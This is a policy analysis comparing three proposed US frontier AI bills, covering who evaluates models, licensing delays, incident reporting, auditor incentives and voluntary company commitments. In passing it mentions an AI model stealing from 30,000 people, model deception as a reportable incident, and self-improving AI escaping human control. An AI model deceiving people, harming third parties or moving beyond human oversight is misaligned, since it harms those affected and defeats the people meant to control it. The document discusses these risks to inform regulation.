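According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who evaluates the models and when a company has to wait for a decision.

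| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Introduced in July, revised in November | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who checks models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
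| Control over release | The government can block a dangerous model | A model needs approval before release | A model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version on July 23, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised one. To limit costs, the July bill gave smaller developers fewer duties. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says the bill focused only on a "handful of companies". It used the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as SB 1047, so his claim, like Wiener's similar one, will become less accurate as computing gets cheaper.

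The bill did less well on vagueness. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron would bring $50 billion in benefits, and the worst catastrophe it could cause would do $1 trillion in damage. Heron passes if the chance of that catastrophe is 4%, which makes the expected damage $40 billion, and fails if the chance is 6%, which makes it $60 billion, but no test can tell 4% from 6%. The definition is also surprisingly lenient if officials apply it literally, since most people would not accept a 4% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from one product.

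The July bill's reporting triggers seem better. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts four kinds of reportable incident. Three require no actual harm, so the federal government would hear about more near misses than California does. The bill grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, did not require a catastrophe to arise from a single incident. The draft would therefore have covered the earlier example of a model that stole from 30,000 people one by one. But its definition of an incident left out deception by a model, which is the subject of the one SB 53 clause that arguably covered the Hugging Face breach.

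*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November Trahan added the risk from self-improving AI to the bill as a new category of catastrophic risk. The worry is that a model that can train a more powerful successor without people could quickly get beyond human control. The addition extends the bill to a danger that may arise entirely inside a company, before there is anything to release.

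**The MONITOR Act** would create a licensing system, which would address one complaint about vagueness very well. Under SB 1047, Plover's developer had to guess whether its model was "close" to a hazardous ability, but with a licence it would know before release. The regulator would still have to make that judgement, and the system would be fair only if the regulator published its standards and applied them consistently.

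Licensing also takes longer. Delay cost Heron's developer $5 million a week, so a four-week wait for an official answer would cost it $20 million. The wait could be shorter if the reviewers worked alongside the company during testing. Every model covered by the bill would need approval, so harmless ones would have to wait too, which brings back the problem that SB 1047's exemption was meant to solve.

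**The SAFE AI Act** comes closest to testing whether a model is safe. Government evaluators would test models before release and also before the company's own staff used them widely, so the bill would cover risks that a check at launch misses. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could let a company like Hugging Face recover its losses without proving that anyone nearly died. Because this part of the bill isn't limited to catastrophes, a developer might also have to pay for many small harms.

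Hashim and colleagues think the most important power of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, is over the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Documentation alone would not do this. However, growth in capabilities is hard to measure, and a poorly chosen limit could hold back harmless work.

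In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill's sponsors promise "clear rules" and an emergency power reserved for serious and immediate danger. The emergency power is well aimed, but how clear the rules are will depend on standards that officials write later. The bill leaves much of the detail to them so that the rules can adapt as AI changes. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, after the first Illinois audits had started.

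### Private verifiers or government evaluators?

Supporters of private verification think a market can keep up with AI better than an agency can. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, praised the July FRONTIER Act in a statement that Capitol Releases published. He wanted a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

Competition should make verifiers faster and cheaper. Real-world outcomes seem less likely to make them careful, because catastrophes are rare. A verifier that approved 20 models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, would still have about an 82% chance of a perfect record. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that one failure can destroy an auditor. That threat gives auditors a real incentive to be careful, but it did not save Enron's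 investors. The July bill had a better safeguard, a yearly government check on auditors' independence.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for checks before release. It argues that a government team might be quicker and more independent than a private industry built from nothing, because there are only about five frontier companies to assess. It adds that such checks are only as strong as the staff and tools behind them. This is a convincing argument for starting with government evaluators, provided Congress funds them. An agency with too few experts would have to delay releases or approve models it hadn't properly examined.

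Political independence also matters. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could appoint the official in charge without Senate confirmation. An official whom one politician can choose and replace may want to please that politician, just as a private verifier may want to please its customers.

### Arguments against compulsory checks

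Critics of licensing reasonably worry about delay, but the federal government already delays releases informally. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given it "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that this amounts to government approval. Five senators called the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque in a letter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A licensing law might therefore make delays more predictable, even if it didn't shorten them.

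Opponents also expect the biggest companies to shape the rules to suit themselves. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed required audits in September. An audit takes a much smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a small one's, so the cost could slow down smaller rivals. But an audit that costs 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. Slow licensing would be a bigger obstacle, because a young company with one model has nothing else to sell while it waits for approval.

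The evidence that companies push for weak rules is clearer. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Hashim supports strict regulation, so this is a critic's reading. But legislators should be cautious about assuming that a company that supports "audits" supports any particular kind of audit.

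The false assurance objection applies best to Illinois. Despite its useless quiz, Heron's developer could publish a report finding that it had "substantially complied" with a law named the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Many readers would conclude that an expert had found Heron safe. The Nimrod's independent reviewer gave the same kind of false assurance. Illinois could easily reduce the risk by requiring each report to state on its first page that the auditor had not judged whether the plan was adequate or the model was safe.

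Others prefer voluntary commitments. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets out a path towards self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment a positive step in many ways but thought it left important questions open.

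Speed is the best argument for the voluntary route. The White House's SI Force has set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois's duty begins. If the companies comply, legislators could see what auditors find before writing permanent rules. States might also act quickly. In November, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended that California gain the power to order emergency shutdowns and cap AI self-improvement, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on it from January.

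But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the companies' offers to host independent monitors but still wanted a law requiring every developer to accept them.
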